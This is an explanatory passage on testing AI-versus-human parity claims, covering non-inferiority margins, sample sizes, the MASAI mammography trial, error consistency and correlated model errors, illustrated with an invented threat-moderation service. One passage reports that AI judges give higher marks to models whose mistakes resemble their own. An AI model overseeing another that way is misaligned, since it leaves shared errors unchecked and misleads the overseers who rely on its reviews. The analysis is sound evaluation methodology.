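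### What to report

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months over possible violence it had spotted on ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, or state how many led to arrests or charges. The referrals could cover most of the real threats or a small fraction of them, and the total alone can't show how many were false alarms. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

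A report on the two message reviewers should give each one's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the conditions under which the service measured them. It should also give the base rate used and the number of threats caught and false alarms to expect from each reviewer in 10,000 reports. Finally, it should state how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, before the AI becomes a better choice than the human. Readers can then apply their own view of how bad each mistake is.

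The break-even figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the base rate. For these two reviewers it equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 199 at a base rate of 0.5% and 49 at 2%. If the service carefully checks 1,000 randomly chosen reports and finds ten threats, the true base rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts the break-even between 55 and 199. The human is the better choice if a miss is less than 55 times as bad as a false alarm, and the AI is better if a miss is more than 199 times as bad. If the ratio is in between, the service needs to check more reports.

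## Testing whether two performances are close enough to call equal

The reviewers' scores are uncertain too, because they come from only 200 messages. Suppose the human and the AI each judge a separate set of 100 threats and each catch 80. The observed difference is zero, but a different sample of threats would have given slightly different scores. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/100), or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 11 points. The AI's true catch rate could therefore be as much as 11 points higher or lower than the human's.

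A standard significance test would find "no significant difference" here, the result Hassan and colleagues used to define parity in translation. But *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a smaller study is more likely to produce this result, even though the groups are no more equal. If the human caught 16 of 20 threats and the AI caught 12, the difference would be 20 percentage points and still not statistically significant.

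### Three kinds of test

Let D be the AI's hit rate minus the human's. A superiority test can show that the AI is better by ruling out D = 0, but failing to rule it out doesn't show that the two are equal. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests need a margin, Δ, the largest difference that the service would treat as unimportant. A non-inferiority test can rule out that the AI is worse by Δ or more. An equivalence test can rule out a difference of Δ or more in either direction, usually with the "two one-sided tests" that Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

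In practice, researchers can compare a confidence interval with the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the possible results include these:

| 95% interval for D, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −11 to +11 | Inconclusive |
| −3 to +3 | Equivalent, and therefore non-inferior |
| −3 to +8 | Non-inferior, but perhaps better by more than the margin |
| +1 to +9 | Superior, and therefore non-inferior |
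| −4 to −1 | Worse, but by less than the margin, so still non-inferior |
| −12 to −6 | Inferior |

The fifth row looks like a contradiction, but a large enough test can detect a difference that is too small to matter.

Equivalence is the right standard when a difference in either direction would be a problem. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a copy of a drug. The 90% interval for the ratio of the copy's measured effect in the body to the original's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The messaging service would welcome an AI that caught more threats at the same false-alarm rate, so it only needs non-inferiority.

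The same data can pass with a 90% interval and fail with a 95% interval, because the first leaves a 5% chance of error at each end and the second leaves 2.5%. Axelsson (2025) notes in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that the European Medicines Agency has argued for accepting only 95% intervals. Axelsson advises researchers to register their choice in advance.

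Some AI research already uses these tests. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with top human performers at reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. An agent counts as non-inferior only if the test rules out that it scores more than one point below them for understanding. In this study, a claim that a change brings an agent up to the human level requires evidence both that the change improved the agent and that the improved agent is non-inferior.

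### Choosing the margin

To choose a margin, the service has to decide how much worse than its human reviewers the AI could be before the service would rather keep the reviewers. At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 reports contain 100 threats. With a margin of 5 points, the AI could miss up to 25 of them, a quarter more than the 20 that the reviewers miss. The service might accept this if the AI answered in seconds and the human queue took two days, but not if speed made no difference.

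Axelsson describes a common rule for drug trials that keeps a new treatment from passing when it barely works. Researchers take the interval for the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo and set the margin at no more than half the interval's lower end. The service could use a simple keyword filter as its placebo. If earlier tests showed that human reviewers catch 12 to 28 percentage points more threats than the filter at the same false-alarm rate, the margin should be at most 6 points. With a margin of 12 points, an AI no better than the filter might pass.

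Axelsson also asks researchers to be consistent about which differences matter. A developer that advertises a two-point gain over its previous model can't reasonably call a five-point shortfall relative to people negligible.

Some tests calculate the margin from the human data instead, as AltRA-Test does from the disagreement among annotators. This avoids an argument about costs because the margin doesn't take them into account. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, studied tests of whether software detects seizures in newborns as well as experts do. In the version they recommend, the margin is the statistical uncertainty in the experts' agreement with each other. That uncertainty is greater in smaller datasets, so smaller studies get a wider margin.

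Whatever the method, researchers should publish the margin and the reasons for it before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose a margin that the results happen to satisfy.

### How many cases

If both reviewers have a true hit rate *p*, the number of threats that each of them has to judge is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ²

The 1.96 limits an AI whose shortfall equals the margin to a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so an AI truly equal to the human passes four times in five. With *p* = 0.8 and Δ = 0.05, *n* is about 1,000. At a base rate of 1%, each reviewer would have to read about 100,000 reports to encounter 1,000 threats.

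| Margin | True position of the AI | Threats per reviewer | Reports per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Equal | 250 | 25,000 |
| 5 points | 2 points better | 490 | 49,000 |
| 5 points | Equal | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 points | 2 points worse | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 2 points | Equal | 6,300 | 630,000 |

Testing an AI that is slightly worse than the human but within the margin takes nearly three times as many threats as testing an equal one, because the test has to distinguish a 2-point shortfall from a 5-point one. Axelsson notes that many methodologists recommend 90% power for such tests, which would raise the 1,000 to about 1,350.

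Adding threats to the test set takes much less work than reading 100,000 reports. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) accept this practice for medical software because a change in prevalence alone does not affect sensitivity or specificity. But human hit rates can change with the base rate, as they may have done in the mammogram experiment, so a test with added threats may misstate the hit rate the AI has to match.

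### Using the same cases for both

The service can also save effort by giving both reviewers the same messages. Threats that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference between them, so the required number depends on *s*, the share of threats that only one of them catches:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*/Δ²

If each reviewer catches 80% of the threats and their mistakes are unrelated, *s* is 32% and *n* is again about 1,000. But both reviewers are now tested on the same threats, so the service needs reference answers for 100,000 reports instead of 200,000. If the reviewers tend to miss the same threats and *s* is only 16%, 500 threats are enough.

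In the original test, both reviewers judged the same 200 messages and disagreed on between 20 and 60 of them. The 95% margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is therefore between ±4.4 and ±7.6 points, depending on the number of disagreements. The claim that the AI does as well "within two percentage points" is true of those 200 messages, but it is unproven for any others because the margin of error is larger than two points.

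### People are a sample too

The calculations so far account for chance in which messages were chosen, but not in which human moderator was. A claim about moderators in general has to account for both.

Medical imaging has a standard design for this, the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which a reader is anyone who interprets the images. In the fully crossed version, every reader judges every case, often once with the AI's help and once without. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, readers usually see the cases in random order and often wait at least a month before seeing the same case again, so that they are less likely to remember it. Petrick and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration write that the agency generally requires a reader study when clinicians have to interpret a device's output.

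Extra cases can't make up for a shortage of readers. If moderators' true hit rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, these are typical 95% intervals for the average moderator, even with unlimited messages:

| Moderators tested | Interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±12.4 points |
| 4 | ±8.0 points |
| 10 | ±3.6 points |
| 25 | ±2.1 points |

The interval for three moderators is especially wide because three people also give a poor estimate of how much moderators vary. The interval therefore extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

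A study with many cases but only three moderators can easily hide how much moderators differ. If each of the three judges 10,000 threats, an analyst who treats the 30,000 verdicts as independent will report a hit rate accurate to within half a percentage point. That margin is more than 20 times too narrow for moderators in general. A very narrow interval is a warning sign in a paper with many judgments from few people.

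People with the same qualification can perform very differently. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* tested 26 radiologists, who had all recently passed the real exam, on ten mock exams. The mock exams were probably harder than the real one, and individual radiologists passed between one and nine of them. If only three of these radiologists had been the baseline, an AI could have looked much better or worse than radiologists depending on which three took part.

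*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, which used 17 radiologists and 500 cases, cites a recommendation to use at least four readers, preferably more. Four is very few if readers vary as much as the invented moderators do. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* had 500 brain-scan reports but only three junior and three senior radiologists, so any conclusion about junior radiologists in general depends on three people. Later researchers often can't correct for variation between readers. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules, warns that its intervals are probably too narrow because none of the studies reported results for each reader and case.

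### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) applied a non-inferiority test to a national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in The Lancet in January 2026, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

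In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for the riskier mammograms, marks on suspicious areas. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Screening normally shows whether a woman has cancer only if she is recalled, which is the selective labels problem again. Interval cancers are a good endpoint because a missed cancer that keeps growing will usually cause symptoms, whichever group the woman was in. The number of cancers found at screening would be less informative because it can rise when screening finds more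 slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

However, some interval cancers develop after the screening, so no reader could have found them. Counting them makes the two groups look more alike. If half of the interval cancers in the standard group were of this kind, a 20% rise in the total would mean a 40% rise in the cancers a reader could have caught.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, a copy of the trial's public registration, the researchers would consider the trial a success if the interval-cancer rate was at most 20% higher with AI. They justified this margin by weighing interval cancers against workload. At the standard group's actual rate, it would have allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Radiologists ended up doing about 92,000 fewer readings per 100,000 women with AI.

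The last three rows of results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, an earlier analysis of the same women:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
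| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. It also cut the number of readings by 44.2%.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Some coverage nevertheless presented the 12% difference as an established benefit. Hall's (2026) *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* reports that AI "facilitated a 12 percent reduction", although it also quotes Gommers and colleagues saying that the study was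 not powered to show superiority.

Even non-inferiority was a close result. The trial had more than 100,000 women, but its precision depends on the number of interval cancers, and there were only 175 (82 with AI and 93 without). Two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above the non-inferiority margin of 1.20. The published interval also matches one calculated from these counts alone, so it doesn't separately account for variation among the 16 radiologists. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for, so the two groups' readers should have been similar in skill. But other radiologists might gain more or less from the AI than these 16 did.

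The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338/(338 + 82). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, some might never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the gap. Encouragingly, Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

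A paired trial could have compared detection more precisely. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI and radiologists read the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.09. MASAI had almost twice as many women, but the interval for its detection ratio was wider, from 1.09 to 1.51. Pairing wouldn't have worked for interval cancers, though, because if doctors follow up a cancer that only the AI flagged, nobody can find out whether it would have become an interval cancer under standard screening.

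MASAI tested radiologists supported by AI, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the radiologists often disagreed with the software. They were instructed to recall the women in its highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. The trial used only one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Its results support using this program to replace most second readings in a similar screening service. Screening with no human reader needs separate evidence.

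### How these tests go wrong

Researchers can turn a failure into a pass by choosing the margin after seeing the data. If the AI's hit rate might be as much as 6.3 points lower than the human's, the AI fails with a margin of 5 points but passes with a margin of 7. Signs of this in a paper are a missing registration, a margin with no stated reason, or a margin just beyond the end of the interval. A margin that close doesn't prove that researchers chose it after seeing the data. MASAI's upper limit was 1.18, just inside the margin of 1.20, but Hernström and colleagues had published the 20% margin, and the sample size calculated from it, almost a year before the interval-cancer results appeared.

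The AI can also pass more easily if the people it is compared with perform worse than usual. Suppose moderators normally catch 85% of threats and the AI catches 78%. If the largest allowed shortfall is 5 points, the AI fails. But if the moderators are rushed during the test and catch only 80%, the shortfall is 2 points and the AI may pass. Axelsson warns that carelessness in general favours a finding of non-inferiority because it blurs real differences. Random errors in the reference answers also blur them. Readers should check whether the human score is lower than similar people achieve elsewhere, and whether the paper describes the conditions they worked under.

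Small losses can also add up over several tests. If a service tests each new version of its AI only against the previous one, with a margin of 5 points, three updates that each lose 4 points could all pass. The AI would then be 12 points worse than the version first compared with people. Axelsson describes this risk for successive medical treatments. A parity claim may have this problem if its latest test included no humans.

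Testing many measures and reporting one gives a poor system several chances to pass. If an AI's true shortfall equals the margin on ten unrelated measures, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A reader can often spot selective reporting by comparing the measure in the abstract with the primary measure in the registration. *Humans vs. Machines* adjusts its p-values when it runs many tests, which reduces the problem but doesn't help if a paper leaves out the tests that failed.

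The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of measure. Kljajic and colleagues re-examined a published seizure detector that an earlier study had reported as non-inferior to experts. The detector failed their recommended test by a wide margin but passed another, which compared its agreement with the majority verdict to the experts' agreement with one another. They also tested a rule on simulated experts and non-experts that requires the AI to match only one of the human raters, whichever one that is. Nearly everyone passed, so the rule was useless for telling experts from non-experts.

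Finally, authors may describe an inconclusive result as a success. Axelsson reports that this is fairly common in non-inferiority trials. The typical sign is a phrase such as "comparable to experts" next to a p-value above 0.05, with no stated margin. If the paper gives a confidence interval, readers can still apply their own margin.

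## Comparing which cases each gets wrong

Even if a large test shows that the AI and the human make mistakes equally often, they can make very different mistakes. Each of the invented reviewers gets 30 of the 200 messages wrong. The AI's 30 might be messages that puzzle everyone, or ones that any moderator would get right. They might include the most dangerous threats, or come mostly from people who write in one language. If the service runs a thousand copies of the AI, all of them may make the same 30 mistakes.

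### Overlap with human mistakes

Two accurate judges will agree on most cases simply because both are usually right. Suppose that each is right 90% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone makes them match on 82%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency that allows for this:

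κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two judges "agree" on a case here if both are right or both are wrong. If each makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and they share five of them, they agree on 90% of cases. Chance alone would produce one shared mistake and 82% agreement, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases, 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means that they tend to err on different cases.

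The two message reviewers are each 85% accurate, so their chance agreement is 74.5%. They disagree on between 20 and 60 of the 200 messages, so κ is between −0.18 and 0.61. κ would be 0.61 if they ranked the messages identically, from most harmless to most dangerous, and differed only in where they set the threshold. A κ below 1 therefore doesn't prove that two judges rank the cases differently.

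κ can also be low when an AI makes only mistakes that people make too. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people must approach 0, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). If the AI got only two of the 200 messages wrong, and the human got the same two wrong along with 28 others, κ would be 0.11. It helps to report the number of shared mistakes next to κ.

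Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on ten people and 16 image classifiers. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The average κ between two people was 0.33. κ was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, but 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. The classifiers made much the same mistakes as each other, but these were only weakly related to the mistakes people made.

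More recent models are closer to people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 object silhouettes that ten people had already classified. The people were right 72% of the time, and 34 of the models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.49. Only four of those 34 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, matched this in their κ with people, and the median for the other 30 was 78% of the human figure. Part of the improvement since 2020 comes from the choice of pictures, because Geirhos and colleagues had already found a smaller gap between people and networks on silhouettes than on the pictures with mixed textures.

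Eighty pictures are also too few to rank the models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to separate one model from another. Pairs of people also varied widely, with κ ranging from 0.15 to 0.81 among the ten who judged the silhouettes.

The November 2026 picture-question study by Kang and colleagues includes newer models. When people read the question first and took their time, one person's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.63 after correcting for chance. The best match between a model and people was about 0.4. Kang and colleagues also asked 12 models to predict what people would answer, for example after a brief glimpse of the picture. These instructions changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers but brought them no closer to people's, so a company can't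 assume that a prompt will make an AI's errors resemble people's.

### How much harm each mistake does

The earlier cost calculations gave every missed threat the same cost, whether it was a schoolyard boast or a plan to shoot someone the next day. To compare severity, the service needs to define grades of harm before the test. People who don't know which reviewer made each mistake should then grade it. The misses might turn out like this:

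| Likely harm from the missed threat | Weight | Human's misses | AI's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: the recipient is frightened | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Moderate: stalking or a slight injury | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Severe: serious injury or death | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Number of misses | | 20 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 58 | 58 |

The AI misses half as many threats as the human but twice as many severe ones, and the average harm per threat is the same for both reviewers. This tie depends on the weights. If a severe miss counted for 30 instead of 10, the totals would be 98 for the human and 138 for the AI. The service should report the number of severe mistakes separately, so that readers who disagree with its weights can still use the result. It should also grade false alarms by severity, since hiding a comment for an hour does much less harm than sending armed police to someone's home.

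Severe mistakes are hard to measure because they are rare. If a reviewer makes none in a test with 100 threats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A service that wants a tighter limit has to test far more threats, or collect severe ones deliberately.

Medicine has the best example of this kind of grading. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions, considering both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of leaving out a necessary one. A mistake counted as severe only if all three rated it so.

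In the study's 2026 revision, following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor checking the advice can easily overlook because nothing in the text is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist doctors write plans for six cases each. They scored doctors and AI systems on whether the plans included the right actions and avoided the wrong ones, giving more weight to actions where a mistake would do more harm. Doctors scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but still lower than the leading models alone. This is good evidence that the models did better on the weighted average but, as in the table of missed threats, an average can't show who makes fewer severe mistakes.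 The automated grader also often counted an action as omitted when a plan only implied it, which may have penalised doctors who write briefly.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) distinguishes mistakes that cause harm, through inappropriate care or withholding needed care, from mistakes that cause "overburden" through unnecessary care. On yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient needs to come in, doctors had low rates of both, while most models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, recommended unnecessary care less often than several others when deciding whether patients could look after themselves, but it caused substantially more harm after some changes to how the patients were described. The doctors did better here, but this doesn't contradict the results of Wu and colleagues, because choosing between two options is a different task from writing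 a complete plan.

### Groups hidden in the total

Suppose that 180 of the 200 messages are in English and 20 are in Spanish, with threats making up half of each group. The two reviewers' usual totals could then break down like this:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| English threats caught | 72 of 90 (80%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
| English harmless messages flagged | 9 of 90 (10%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| Spanish threats caught | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
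| Spanish harmless messages flagged | 1 of 10 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |

On Spanish messages, the AI does no better than a coin toss. Its strong English results offset this in the overall results, but they don't help a Spanish speaker whose report it dismisses. Speech recognition systems have had similar gaps between groups of speakers.

The service should compare the AI with its human moderators within each group, because the moderators may also do worse in some groups. If they speak little Spanish, an AI that is poor at Spanish could still be an improvement. The service should also look at hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, since misses endanger recipients and false alarms get innocent senders punished.

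A test that represents each group in proportion to its size will usually contain too few cases from small groups. If the AI catches five out of ten Spanish threats, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. To measure that rate to within ten points, the service needs roughly 100 Spanish threats, so it has to collect more. It should also choose the groups in advance, since a few groups in a long list will look bad by chance.

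Totals can also hide differences between kinds of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compares people with 18 models on questions written to make models fail. People did worst on mathematics (76%) and best on questions about images (84%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on images (83%). The order of the categories is reversed, but the scores themselves can't be compared because the people and the models answered somewhat different sets of questions.

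### Two reviewers or two copies

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of threats, and the service acts if either flags a message. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of threats get past both, so together they catch 96%. Two copies of one model that always give the same answer miss the same 20%, so together they still catch 80%.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often two judges make the same mistake. If their miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share of threats that both miss is

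*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

When both miss 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

| Correlation between misses | Threats caught by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 83% |
| 1 | 80% |

Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies of a model can give different answers, but this variation doesn't help much. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times each on a path-following task with the same 300 images, and the κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. At that level of agreement, two copies that each catch 80% of threats would together catch between 81% and 86%. Letting the model reason for longer may make its mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from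 the same model were more likely to be identical when its reasoning mode was on.

Using a different model helps more than asking the same one again. On rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and 0.59 between answers from different ones. Errors from different models are therefore still far from independent, as larger studies have also found.

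*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models. When it compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, mistakes overlapped more as capability rose, even after accounting for the overlap expected from accuracy alone. The study also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI that checks another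 AI may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

These two studies used models that are now old, but newer ones still tend to fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A few of the 17 could have wrong reference answers.

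Buying the second model from another company, a common precaution, may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) and used their internal activity to determine which claims they treated as true. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Shared mistakes depend on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation, so a more accurate second model can be a better choice than one less similar to the first.

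For larger panels, a formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation *r* among *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were less correlated and were equivalent to 3.51. A majority vote can even be less accurate than the panel's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5%.

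People's errors aren't independent either. In the two image experiments, the average κ between people was 0.33 and 0.49. If moderators' misses were that closely related, two moderators who each catch 80% of threats would together catch 88% to 91%, rather than the 96% expected if their misses were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Nine such forecasters are equivalent to about 2.6 to 5 independent ones.

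When researchers have compared people and AI models on similar tasks, people have usually varied more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the models were equivalent to 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges, while the people were equivalent to 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03.

Repetition matters even if each message gets only one reviewer. Suppose one of the service's 20 moderators doesn't recognise a slang term for a gun. If messages go to moderators at random, a threat that depends on the term has a one in 20 chance of reaching that moderator and getting through. If the service replaces all 20 with copies of an AI that doesn't know the term, every such threat gets through, and a sender who discovers this can keep using the term.

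The same thing can happen across companies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap, but an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to be judged fairly by the others.

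### Whether low overlap is good news

If the AI and the human err on different messages, each can catch some of the other's mistakes. The doctors in the study by Wu and colleagues often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of these to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. In the picture-question study, each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the stronger models, about three quarters of these came from three benchmarks, including V\*, where participants couldn't zoom in, so the display may explain much of the models' advantage there.

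But low overlap also makes the AI's failures harder to foresee. Moderators know from experience which messages are difficult, so they would naturally check the AI's work only on those and miss any mistakes it makes on messages they find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Someone who saw a model solve a difficult logic problem would reasonably but wrongly trust it to count the chairs in a photograph.

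An AI's unfamiliar mistakes are an advantage if a moderator also reads every message, because the moderator will often notice them. But if moderators read only the messages that look difficult to them, they will miss the AI's mistakes on messages that look easy. Low overlap between human and AI mistakes is therefore a better reason to add an AI alongside a human reviewer than to replace the reviewer.

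Testing can make unfamiliar mistakes more predictable. Copies of a model tend to fail on the same cases, so a weakness that the service finds once will probably recur, and the service can send similar messages to a person. A different model may also help. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people answered 518 questions correctly, and nine or more of the eleven stronger models failed on only two of them. But neither method helps much with kinds of message that nobody thought to test.

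The service can also measure how well its moderators predict the AI's mistakes. It could show them the 200 messages without the AI's verdicts and ask them to pick the 40 they think the AI is most likely to get wrong. A random pick of 40 would include about six of the AI's 30 mistakes. If the moderators find 20, the service can use their judgment to help decide which messages need a human check, but if they find only six or seven, it needs another way to choose.

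## Testing on cases unlike the benchmark

The 200 messages come from one period and one group of users, and their reference answers follow one version of the company's policy. All of this will change once the AI is in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system handles in use, and it can mean that a parity claim that was true of the benchmark is no longer true.

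### How the cases change

Suppose the messaging service opens in a new country. The reviewers now see slang and jokes that appeared in none of the 200 messages, although the correct verdict on any particular message is the same as before. Researchers call this covariate shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, define it as a change in P(X), the mix of cases, while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer being right for a given case, stays the same. (If only the base rate changes, the service can recalculate from the rates it already has.)

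The meaning of "threat" can change too, which is known as concept drift. After an attack, the service might decide that posting someone's home address with a date counts as a credible threat, even though it didn't last year. Retesting on the old messages wouldn't reveal any problem, because their reference answers follow last year's policy. The retest could even score an AI that still applies that policy above moderators who follow the new one.

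People also adapt their wording to the reviewer. A sender whose message gets blocked can rephrase it and try again. If each new wording has a 10% chance of getting past the AI, about 27% of senders willing to try three times will succeed (1 − 0.9³). No fixed set of messages can measure this, because what senders write depends on which reviewer they face.

### Comparing two drops

New cases may simply be harder for everyone. The service should therefore give them to the human reviewers as well, and compare how far each score falls:

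| | Benchmark | New country | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| AI | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

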